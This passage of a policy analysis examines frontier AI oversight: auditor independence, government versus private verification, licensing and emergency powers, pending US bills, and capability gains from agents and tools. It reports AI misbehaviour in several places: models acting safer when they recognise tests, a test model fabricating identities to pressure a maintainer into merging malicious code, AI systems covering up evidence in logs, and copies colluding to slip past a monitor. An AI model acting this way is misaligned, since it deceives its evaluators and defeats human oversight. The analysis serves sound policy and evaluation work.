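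The assessment at Anthropic raised a similar problem. One member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

METR's record is some evidence that it can be critical anyway. It called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and publicised the scale of the later redactions. It can also afford to work without fees because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to an August 2026 funding update.

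The concern about auditors' authority is harder to answer. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and it could not require the compute check that Anthropic dropped. Illinois's law will give auditors a right to unredacted documents, but they will depend on developers for their fees.

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every assessor that holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

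### Government testers or private verifiers

Governments also have testers, mainly CAISI in the US Commerce Department and the UK's AI Security Institute. They can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private group would struggle to obtain, and they don't depend on fees from developers. But they test models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse to show them something, just as it can refuse METR.

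Bills before Congress would change this. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills propose private verification organisations, which would check developers on the public's behalf. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator who is there every day can notice that a team has skipped a test or ignored a warning, which a visitor might learn only if someone mentioned it. Amodei has compared METR's role at Anthropic to that of the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's role.

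Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which criticised SB 53 as a model for federal law, wants the government to do the checking at first. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent private market for this work doesn't yet exist and will take time to develop. It adds that even if one develops, the government must be able to act when private assurers fail.

Under the plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, government examiners would at first conduct all the examinations. Once the government certified that there were enough competent private verifiers for a type of risk, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government's examiners. Later, two private verifiers would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Officials would always keep a share of the examinations so they could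 reproduce the verifiers' work.

ARI would have private verifiers check only compliance. The government itself would always judge whether a framework is adequate, because that judgment shapes the next set of standards.

The plan also includes measures to stop developers from choosing a verifier for its leniency. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers would rotate, and the plan would restrict job moves between examiners and the companies they examine. A marked difference between two assessments of the same developer would trigger a review, so a stricter verifier's assessment could expose a lenient one. ARI would give verifiers some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same risks, but would reduce that protection once the public had to rely on the verifiers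 alone.

The best argument for using private verifiers, as ARI concedes, is that the government probably can't do all the work. ARI's plan covers five types of risk. Examining six developers once for each type would take 30 examinations per cycle, or 60 with two examiners for each, and some models would need examining more than once. That would be a heavy load even for the EU AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit. Private groups can also specialise, as SecureBio does in biology, and several were already testing models before any law required it.

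Private verifiers may also be better protected from politics. A government that wants faster development can cut its testers' budget, and one that dislikes a company can treat it more harshly. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration has prevented model releases "based on unspecified criteria". A verifier working to a published standard would have less room to be lenient or harsh for political reasons.

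ARI still has the better case on who should make the final decision, because a developer that picks its only examiner has a reason to pick an easy one. But ARI's plan depends on the government hiring people who understand frontier models. Without them, officials couldn't examine the models well or tell a careful private verifier from a careless one.

Both approaches depend on having something definite to verify. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, doubts that this exists for loss-of-control risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outside investigators to generate new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators.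 By that standard, the redactions at Anthropic were harmful, because others can't use hidden evidence to develop better safeguards.

### When models outgrow or recognise the tests

Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can't measure further progress. If one model solves 196 of 200 tasks and its successor solves 199, the successor might be slightly better or far better. In its November assessment, METR noted this problem with Anthropic's benchmarks.

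Evaluators can write harder tests, but these take longer to build and run. They can also rely on other evidence, such as how a company's own researchers use the model, as METR increasingly does. That evidence is in the company's internal records, so a law that gives testers access only to the model will give them less and less of what they need.

Another problem is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 4 percent of the tasks it treats as real, but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, 500 test runs will produce about 2 violations instead of 20, and the model will look ten times safer than it is. METR raised concerns about test awareness in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, according to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur.

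A test by the UK institute shows how hard such results can be to interpret. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have been safer or just better at spotting the test. Using real targets makes a test more convincing but puts people at risk.

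Auditors can partly avoid this problem by examining what a model did in ordinary use, when it had no reason to suspect a test. They would need the company's activity logs, which may contain customers' private data. They would also need training records to see whether the company had trained the model on the tests or close copies of them. The logs themselves may be unreliable. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wants companies to protect the tools that record what models do as critical security infrastructure. Before relying on the logs, an auditor would have to check which people or AI systems could alter them.

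## Government power to delay, restrict or stop a model

An outside tester can report a dangerous flaw, but the developer still decides what happens to the model. A government needs legal power to overrule the developer. It might be authorized to inspect a model before release, control who gets early access, require a license for release, or issue an emergency order against a model already in use.

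### What happens if officials do nothing

Suppose Heron's provider tells an agency in April that it wants to release the model on 1 June, and the agency is too short of staff to read the file. If the agency has only a right to inspect the model, Heron goes on sale on 1 June. If it controls early access, Heron stays with the customers already approved until officials approve more. If release needs a licence, nobody outside the company gets Heron. If the agency can only issue emergency orders, Heron goes on sale and stays there, however much harm it does.

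Under licensing, the developer and its customers pay for a slow agency. When officials have only an emergency power, the model's victims pay.

The burden of proof differs too. Officials seeking an emergency order usually have to show that a model is dangerous, while a licence applicant has to show that its model is safe enough. When a model is new, there may be little evidence either way, so the outcome can depend on who bears that burden.

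### American practice in 2026

Under the White House order of 2 June 2026, a developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. Both steps are voluntary and are meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences first.

The 30 days run before the partners get the model, so a developer with a model ready on 1 March could give officials access until 31 March and then open it to partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage lasts before public release. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if officials delayed the release.

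According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which ended public access to them. Export controls restrict sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals, and a company that offers a model to the public has trouble verifying its users' location or nationality.

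The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, sees a stark contradiction with the order's promise not to create mandatory licensing. There may be no legal contradiction, because the promise limits only what the order's section on frontier models can authorise, and the order leaves the agencies' other powers intact. But developers had seen the government take a model away from the public without a licensing law.

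The government next asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, and Stan describes it as the first of its kind before an American launch. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June, which Altman publicly called "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the request delayed OpenAI by at least 12 days.

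On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was also deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had run their own early-access programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), their partner lists now needed government approval.

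The White House says that the June order creates no approval requirement and that participation is voluntary, though CNBC's sources disputed that it was voluntary. A developer may be free to refuse and still expect to suffer for it. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls served as an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It is still an inference that OpenAI gave in to a threat. OpenAI may have shared the government's security concerns, and its announcement mentions only a request.

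GPT-5.6 stayed restricted until officials agreed to a wider launch, so for those 12 days the arrangement worked much like a licence. It lacked the protections that usually come with a licence, such as a published test, a deadline and a right of appeal. It also came before August, when the White House finalised the testing framework that the June order had called for.

That framework is still not public. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite a September agreement between the two that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

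Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but they could publish the deadlines, the criteria and the names of the people who decide. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangement outsiders would have no reliable way to find out.

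### European withdrawal and Chinese filing

The EU does not license general-purpose models. A signatory of the code of practice must send the AI Office its report on a model by the release date, but it can release the model without waiting for a response. The Commission's strongest powers come from Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk.

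Before the Commission makes such a request, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's offers binding. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request, although the provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice. As far as the public record shows, the Commission had not ordered any model off the market by early December 2026.

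Evaluation and dialogue take time, so this procedure suits a danger that officials can study for months. It would be less useful if a model suddenly started helping attackers, unless the Commission was willing to go straight to a withdrawal.

China comes closer to licensing. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The legal term is filing, but in practice providers wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so the regulator can keep a service off the market by not responding.

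The Chinese system tests mostly for forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights, rather than for catastrophic risk. Under a 2024 standard from the national cybersecurity standards committee, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. A model could pass easily even if it were very good at carrying out cyberattacks on power stations.

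### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would give officials explicit power to stop a model, but none has become law. According to press releases carried by Targeted News Service, Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a discussion draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

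The table draws mainly on the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Trigger | A finding that a model is dangerous | Any planned release of an advanced model | Planned release or internal use, or an emergency |
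| Standard for blocking | Danger, with no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Breach of federal standards, or unacceptable danger |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |

Only the MONITOR Act would create full licensing. Hashim and colleagues see it as writing the administration's current practice into law, which would at least open that practice to debate. The SAFE draft would let the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency orders to halt a model. It would also allow limits on the pace of development.

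A vague standard for blocking a model gives whoever applies it wide discretion, but a precise one is hard to write. The original July 2026 version of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, which Trahan led with the Republican Jay Obernolte, for example, would have had independent verifiers judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

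A model might have expected benefits of $40 billion but also risk a catastrophe that would cost $2 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected loss is $20 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $60 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet measure such a probability to within two percentage points, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

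The July bill also defined an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be imminent, but not the harm. A model that might help someone build a weapon in three years would pose a present risk, so officials could treat it as an emergency today. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE power more narrowly, as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording protects developers better, but officials might have to wait until an attack was close before acting.

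A developer with a blocked model would need a fast appeal, because a frontier model can be outdated within months. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets companies challenge a final agency decision in court unless another statute rules this out. Courts mostly ask whether the agency acted reasonably and defer to its technical judgement, so a developer could spend a year in court and win only an order for the same officials to reconsider. The SAFE draft's sponsors promise "due process". The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

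The SAFE draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network while doing unrelated work, the hospital could claim damages from the developer even if nobody at the developer had ordered the attack. This liability would give developers a reason to hold back a model that the evaluators wrongly passed. The incentive would be weaker for the largest disasters, where the damages could exceed what the company is able to pay.

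In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give the government the power to block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies.

In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would take effect only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was. A bill that gives one agency the power to stop models can have that effect if it also shuts out other agencies and sets a high threshold for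 using that power. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

### OpenAI's alternative to licensing

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day President Trump signed the June order. The plan would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, before public release. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and could recommend changes, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

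Under this plan, if CAISI found that Heron helps novices grow a dangerous virus, Heron's provider would have to publish the finding and explain its response, but could then release Heron anyway. Bad publicity, customers and the threat of lawsuits might stop the release. However, the blueprint also argues that governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with leaving the decision on each model to the company that profits from it.

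The deadline rule has a similar weakness. It protects developers from an agency that never answers, but Congress could also use it to end the reviews in practice by cutting CAISI's budget. A law could instead require the agency to ask a court for more time and explain why it needs it, so that neither the agency nor the developer could get its way just by waiting.

### The argument for licensing

The case for licensing rests on four premises:

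1. Releasing a frontier model can cause severe harm.
2. A release is hard to reverse.
3. Tests can find the danger in time.
4. The government will judge competently and lawfully.

If all four are true, requiring approval will sometimes prevent a disaster that an emergency order would come too late to stop. Whether that justifies delaying safe models depends on how often it happens and how long the delays are.

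Few people in this debate deny that releasing a model could cause severe harm, but opponents of licensing argue that delay causes harm too. For example, a model that finds software weaknesses can help a criminal attack a hospital's network, but it can also help the hospital repair it, and waiting for a licence delays the repair. The June order warns more generally against stifling innovation "with overly burdensome regulation".

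Giving defenders early access answers much of this objection in computer security. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which could fix their systems while the public waits. Early access works less well in biology, because a country can't develop and distribute a vaccine in a few weeks. The public's safety would depend on the model's filters, and the regulator would have to judge whether those were good enough.

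A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as happened in June when the public lost access to Mythos and Fable. One view is that, because release can be reversed in this way, officials need only an emergency power, and everyone can use the model until something goes wrong.

Shutting down a model doesn't undo what users have already done with it. Someone who used it to find weaknesses in a power company's software still has the list after the shutdown. Emergency orders are therefore a reasonable substitute for licensing only where harm builds up slowly enough for officials to notice it. They are a very poor substitute when a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, since no one can switch off other people's copies.

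Evaluators miss some of a model's abilities, and some models behave better when they recognise a test. A licence could therefore give false assurance, and customers might take less care because the government had approved the model. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates AI development, is one example of something that is hard to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the "spine" of OpenAI's blueprint, yet OpenAI concedes that policymakers "currently lack reliable ways to measure progress toward it".

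Imperfect tests can still help a regulator approve fewer dangerous models. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 60 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would stop 3 dangerous models and about 10 safe ones. It would approve about 87 models, of which 2 would be dangerous. That is 2.3 percent of approved models, compared with 5 percent if the regulator approved every model.

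So the regulator would have more than halved the danger while holding up about three safe models for each dangerous one. That trade-off looks good if the safe models wait two weeks for a second test, but much worse if they wait a year or if the dangerous models would have done little harm. The result also gets worse as models learn to recognise tests. If the test caught only 10 percent of dangerous models, it would flag them no more often than safe ones, and the licence would be nearly useless.

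**Government judgement.** American experience in 2026 is the best evidence against licensing. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but points out that the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and that a president could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Even an honest agency might lack the experts to judge a frontier model, and long applications would burden small developers more than large ones. OpenAI's blueprint warns against "locking today's industry structure into law".

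Supporters of licensing can reply that officials have the power to restrict models even without a licensing law, as the administration did with three models in June. A statute with published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal could leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now. Despite its complaints, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with similar protections.

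Letting outsiders do the technical work would also reduce the dependence on officials. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would base permits on independent private audits, which would help with a shortage of government experts. It would do less to prevent political abuse if an official could still refuse a permit after a favorable audit.

The argument for licensing is therefore strongest for models with downloadable parameters, because a mistaken release cannot be undone. For a model on the developer's own servers, requiring early access for officials and giving them emergency powers might achieve most of the same benefit with less delay, provided they could act within hours.

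### A model that is never released

Suppose a developer trains a model that is excellent at AI research and lets only its own staff use it. The developer could ask the US government whether the model qualifies as a covered frontier model, but the June order's 30-day review comes before a planned release to partners, and this developer isn't planning one. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would apply only to a release. China's measures don't cover a model that the public can't use, and in Europe the developer can argue that the AI Act doesn't either.

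The SAFE draft covers more, because its evaluators would also test a model before internal use. An emergency power could also apply to internal models if the law defined the danger broadly enough. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counted catastrophic risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which would include a model the developer never released. But officials can't issue an order against a model they don't know about, so they would need inspectors, reporting duties or a whistleblower.

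A licence that applies only to release could make this problem worse. If selling a model requires months of review and using it internally requires none, a developer has a reason to use its most capable model only internally.

### Parameters already downloaded

Suppose a developer publishes a model's parameters. A week later, when 5,000 people have copies, officials discover that the model can help make a nerve agent and order the developer to withdraw it. The developer and the main download sites delete their copies, but the other 5,000 still work. Their owners can share them and retrain them not to refuse dangerous requests. A European recall would face the same difficulty.

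Officials could still make the model harder to run. It has 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, so it needs about 800 gigabytes of memory, or ten chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Few people own that much hardware, so an order to cloud companies not to run the model would stop many casual users. But compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would reduce the memory needed to 200 gigabytes, which fits on three such chips. A small model would run on a laptop, so an order to cloud companies would stop almost no one from using it.

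Any effective check therefore has to come before a model's parameters are published. The July version of the House of Representatives bill reflected this by treating their release as a possible "substantial modification" of the model. A developer that had safely offered a model on its own servers for a year might have needed a new risk assessment before letting anyone download it.

An American licence also wouldn't prevent a foreign developer such as DeepSeek from publishing a model abroad. Under OpenAI's blueprint, federal agencies would bar frontier systems from government computers unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That could keep an untested model away from an agency's files, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from using the model against the agency.

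## Capabilities added after training, and AI agents

Most rules for frontier AI, including those on safety reports and recalls, apply to a model. But people rarely use a model on its own, and what they add can greatly change what it can do.

### Models, systems and agents

A model is a file of trained parameters that takes in text and produces more text. A system surrounds the model with other software, such as a chat window, standing instructions, a memory of earlier conversations, and tools like a web browser. The AI Act makes the same distinction. The European Commission says a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. An agent is a system that acts over many steps, choosing each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

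Suppose a user wants Heron, the hypothetical model from the European example, to break into a company's network. What Heron can do depends on the software around it, even though its parameters stay the same. The model alone can only write a command that might reveal a weakness. A system that includes Heron can run the command and return the output to the model. An agent built on Heron can repeat this 300 times overnight, keeping notes on what failed, until it gets in.

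Lawmakers had a practical reason to regulate models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that when capabilities came mainly from ever larger pretraining runs, regulators could watch a few companies with a lot of scarce hardware and roughly predict what their next models could do. Caputo considers the AI Act's use of the word "model" reasonable for its time but now a liability, because systems and agents may become major sources of risk instead. The essay dates from early 2025, when many people thought pretraining was reaching its limits, but its point about wording holds even if pretraining still helps.

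### Three ways to add ability

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for capability improvements that don't come from pretraining or standard later training. It describes three kinds that already exist.

**Inference gain** comes from using more computation when the model answers, either by letting it reason for longer or by letting it try many times. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10 percent of tries, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 41 percent in 5 tries and 88 percent in 20. Repeated tries work well for hacking because success is easy to recognise. Longer reasoning can also help a small model catch up with a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini when it repeatedly combined its own draft solutions.

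**Systems gain** comes from the tools and software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown weakness in real software. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Building such software takes skill but costs far less than pretraining, and anyone can copy the design once it is public.

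**Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have. An intelligence agency might give a model its secret list of unpatched software flaws. This kind has the least evidence because the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but they concede that the size of the effect is very hard to estimate.

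All three weaken pre-release tests, because developers can test a model only with the tools, computing time and data they have and think to use.

### Two scores for one model

Suppose a model completes 70 percent of the tasks in a hacking test on the standard setup, and all of them on a setup its developer adapted for it. A rival model completes 75 percent on the standard setup. The rival scores higher on the standard setup, but the first model has the highest score of the three.

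If the first developer's safety framework required stronger safeguards at 80 percent, the developer could avoid them by testing only on the standard setup.

A pre-release evaluation should report both scores. The standard score lets outsiders compare models. The adapted score is better evidence of what a skilled user could do, so the choice of safeguards should normally depend on it. Even that score may be too low, since somebody may find a better setup after release. Goemans and colleagues call a model's absolute ceiling an "increasingly elusive target". They propose that developers instead assess what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. Developers would then test differently for a lone criminal with $10,000 and a month to spend than for a foreign intelligence service.

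The EU's code of practice comes close to requiring both scores. When testing a model, signatories must match the skill of likely attackers and the tools that the model's expected users will have (Samwald et al.). Their report to the AI Office must also compare scores across evaluation settings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that some testing already varied the computation allowed, with flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

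California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments but doesn't specify a test setup. A developer that knew about the higher score and published only the lower one might violate the law's ban on misleading statements, but the attorney general would have to show that the omission misled people about catastrophic risk.

### When a changed model counts as new

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run until its retirement, however much its own provider changes it. This stops a provider from avoiding its duties by giving an update a new name. The provider must also keep counting training compute after release. If it releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and later adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total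 passes the EU threshold of 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission.

The guidelines treat another company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider takes on the Article 55 duties to assess and reduce that risk.

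Suppose Heron has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Another company could use up to 4 × 10^25 operations to retrain it without passing the one-third threshold, four times the amount at which a model trained from scratch is presumed to pose systemic risk. A far smaller change could be dangerous. For example, training Heron on 10 billion tokens of expert hacking sessions would take 3 × 10^22 operations, or 0.025 percent of the original compute.

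If the modifying company can't learn or estimate Heron's training compute, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is one-twelfth of the threshold for a company that knows or can estimate the figure.

The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on a given amount of extra data takes more compute. It admits that few modifications may currently exceed the threshold. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that the hacking version is significantly different even though it took very little compute to make. But the Commission tells companies in its General FAQ that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and a company that relied on this would have good reason to object to being treated as one.

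California has no one-third rule. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a new transparency report before it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. SB 53 lets large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial. Because the law's compute count includes fine-tuning, the state could add Heron's original compute to that of a small company that fine-tunes it, and call the company a frontier developer. The company could argue that only the computing operations it ran itself should count. Even if the state won, the company would mainly have to publish a transparency report, and SB 53's civil penalties wouldn't apply to it because it is small.

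### Tools, updates and agents in the EU code

The code's safety chapter applies to models, but signatories also have to consider the software that others may build a model into and the computing power available when it runs. A version with extra tools counts as a version of the same model, so a provider can't test only the version without tools and ignore the one with a web browser.

A signatory must update its model report when a change after release can undermine its safety case. Such changes include further training, new tools and more computation per answer. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before offering the change to customers. It must also send an updated report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

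A full assessment before every update would be slow, since 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the code and developers may add features every week. The code lets signatories reuse earlier work that still applies, and doesn't require them to update it for changes that don't matter. This is sensible, but it means the provider decides whether its own new feature is important enough to test.

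The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says that the rules for models and for AI systems both apply to them, and that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission could therefore designate a model that is below the compute threshold. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

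### Three changes to Heron

Suppose Heron's provider has signed the code, has more than $500 million in revenue and runs Heron on its own servers. After its release in June 2027, Heron gets more reasoning time, a start-up builds an agent on it, and a customer sets many copies to work together.

**More thinking time.** In September the provider raises the limit on Heron's reasoning from 50,000 tokens per answer to 5 million. The longest answers now take about 5 × 10^18 operations, which don't count towards any training threshold. Under the code, the provider must reassess Heron before making the change if the extra time could materially undermine its safety case. In California the provider could say that it hasn't modified Heron, because the parameters are the same. If it is right, no one has to produce a new report.

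A start-up with twelve employees gives Heron a debugger, a browser and a memory, which raises the model's success rate on a hacking test from 10 to 60 percent. Because the start-up has done no training, EU rules don't treat it as the provider of a modified model. They do treat it as the provider of an AI system, but the heavy duties on system providers apply only to listed high-risk uses, such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and only from December 2027. A general hacking tool probably isn't on the list. Heron's provider must reassess the model once it has good reason to think the agent matters, and the code requires it to monitor how people use Heron. But neither the code nor the guidelines require the start-up to run the hacking test or to tell Heron's provider the result.

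The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law applies to companies that have trained a frontier model or started to train one. The start-up has done neither, so it has no duties under SB 53. Heron's provider hasn't released a modified version, so it probably doesn't have to produce a new report.

A customer could use 1,000 copies of Heron to attack a company, with one copy dividing the company's computers among the others and each of those carrying out a small, apparently harmless task. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time might miss the attack. The code lists interactions between models, and their tendency to collude, as possible sources of systemic risk. If Heron's provider sold the team of copies as a product, it would have to consider those risks before launch, but a customer that assembles the team has no such duty under the code or SB 53. If the customer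 also includes models from two other companies, each of the three providers might show that its own model is acceptably safe, but nobody would have to test the whole team.

| Change | Duty in the EU | Duty in California | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More thinking time | Heron's provider reassesses first, if the change is material | New report only if Heron is "substantially modified" | Possibly no duty in California |
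| Start-up's agent | Heron's provider reassesses once it has grounds; the start-up follows the rules for AI systems | Probably none for either company | The start-up needn't test for catastrophic risks |
| Team of copies | Heron's provider, especially if it sells the team | Probably none unless the provider sells a modified version | Nobody has to test a team with several companies' models |

New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, so their laws will probably leave similar gaps. The June 2026 White House order wouldn't fill them, because it places no duties on these companies.

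### Rules for systems, companies, agents and clouds

Goemans and colleagues review several ways to fill these gaps. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators moved some responsibility from model developers to the companies that build on their models. However, the group doesn't propose excusing developers from responsibility, and it discusses the drawbacks of each remedy.

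Rules for systems would deal with the start-up most directly. A company whose product is much more capable than the model underneath would have to test it and add safeguards, as model developers do now. Such companies would be hard to find, because thousands build on frontier models and most of their products, such as language-learning apps, add no dangerous ability. Applying the duty to all of them would waste nearly everyone's effort, but it could be limited to products made for areas such as hacking, programming or AI research.

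Rules that apply to whole companies, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour, could require an internal review whenever a developer gives a model more time to reason or finds a powerful new way to use it. Such a requirement would cover the first change to Heron but would do little about downloadable models that outsiders modify. It could also turn into paperwork that large companies manage more easily than small ones.

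Rules could limit what AI agents may access, require each agent to have an identifier, and set standards for how agents communicate. Investigators could then use the identifiers to trace an attack to the customer who ran the agents. But a criminal with a downloaded model could leave out the identifier. Researchers have also only begun to develop tests for groups of agents.

Cloud companies could check who their customers are, scan for signs of misuse, or look for unusual spikes in computation. When attackers are rare, even an accurate check can flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 20 of whom are planning attacks. A scan that catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 18 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. If a second, independent signal catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent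 of innocent customers, requiring both would leave about 16 attackers and 10 innocent customers. Goemans and colleagues also think the methods look most promising in combination, but they doubt that scanning customers' work on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. An attacker's computing pattern may also look much like that of a legitimate security company.

Societies could also prepare for attacks that get past every other safeguard. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used. Such preparation is the only one of these remedies that still works against a secret system built on a downloaded model, but it takes time, and most of the cost falls on people who had no part in building the AI.

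### The case for starting with the model

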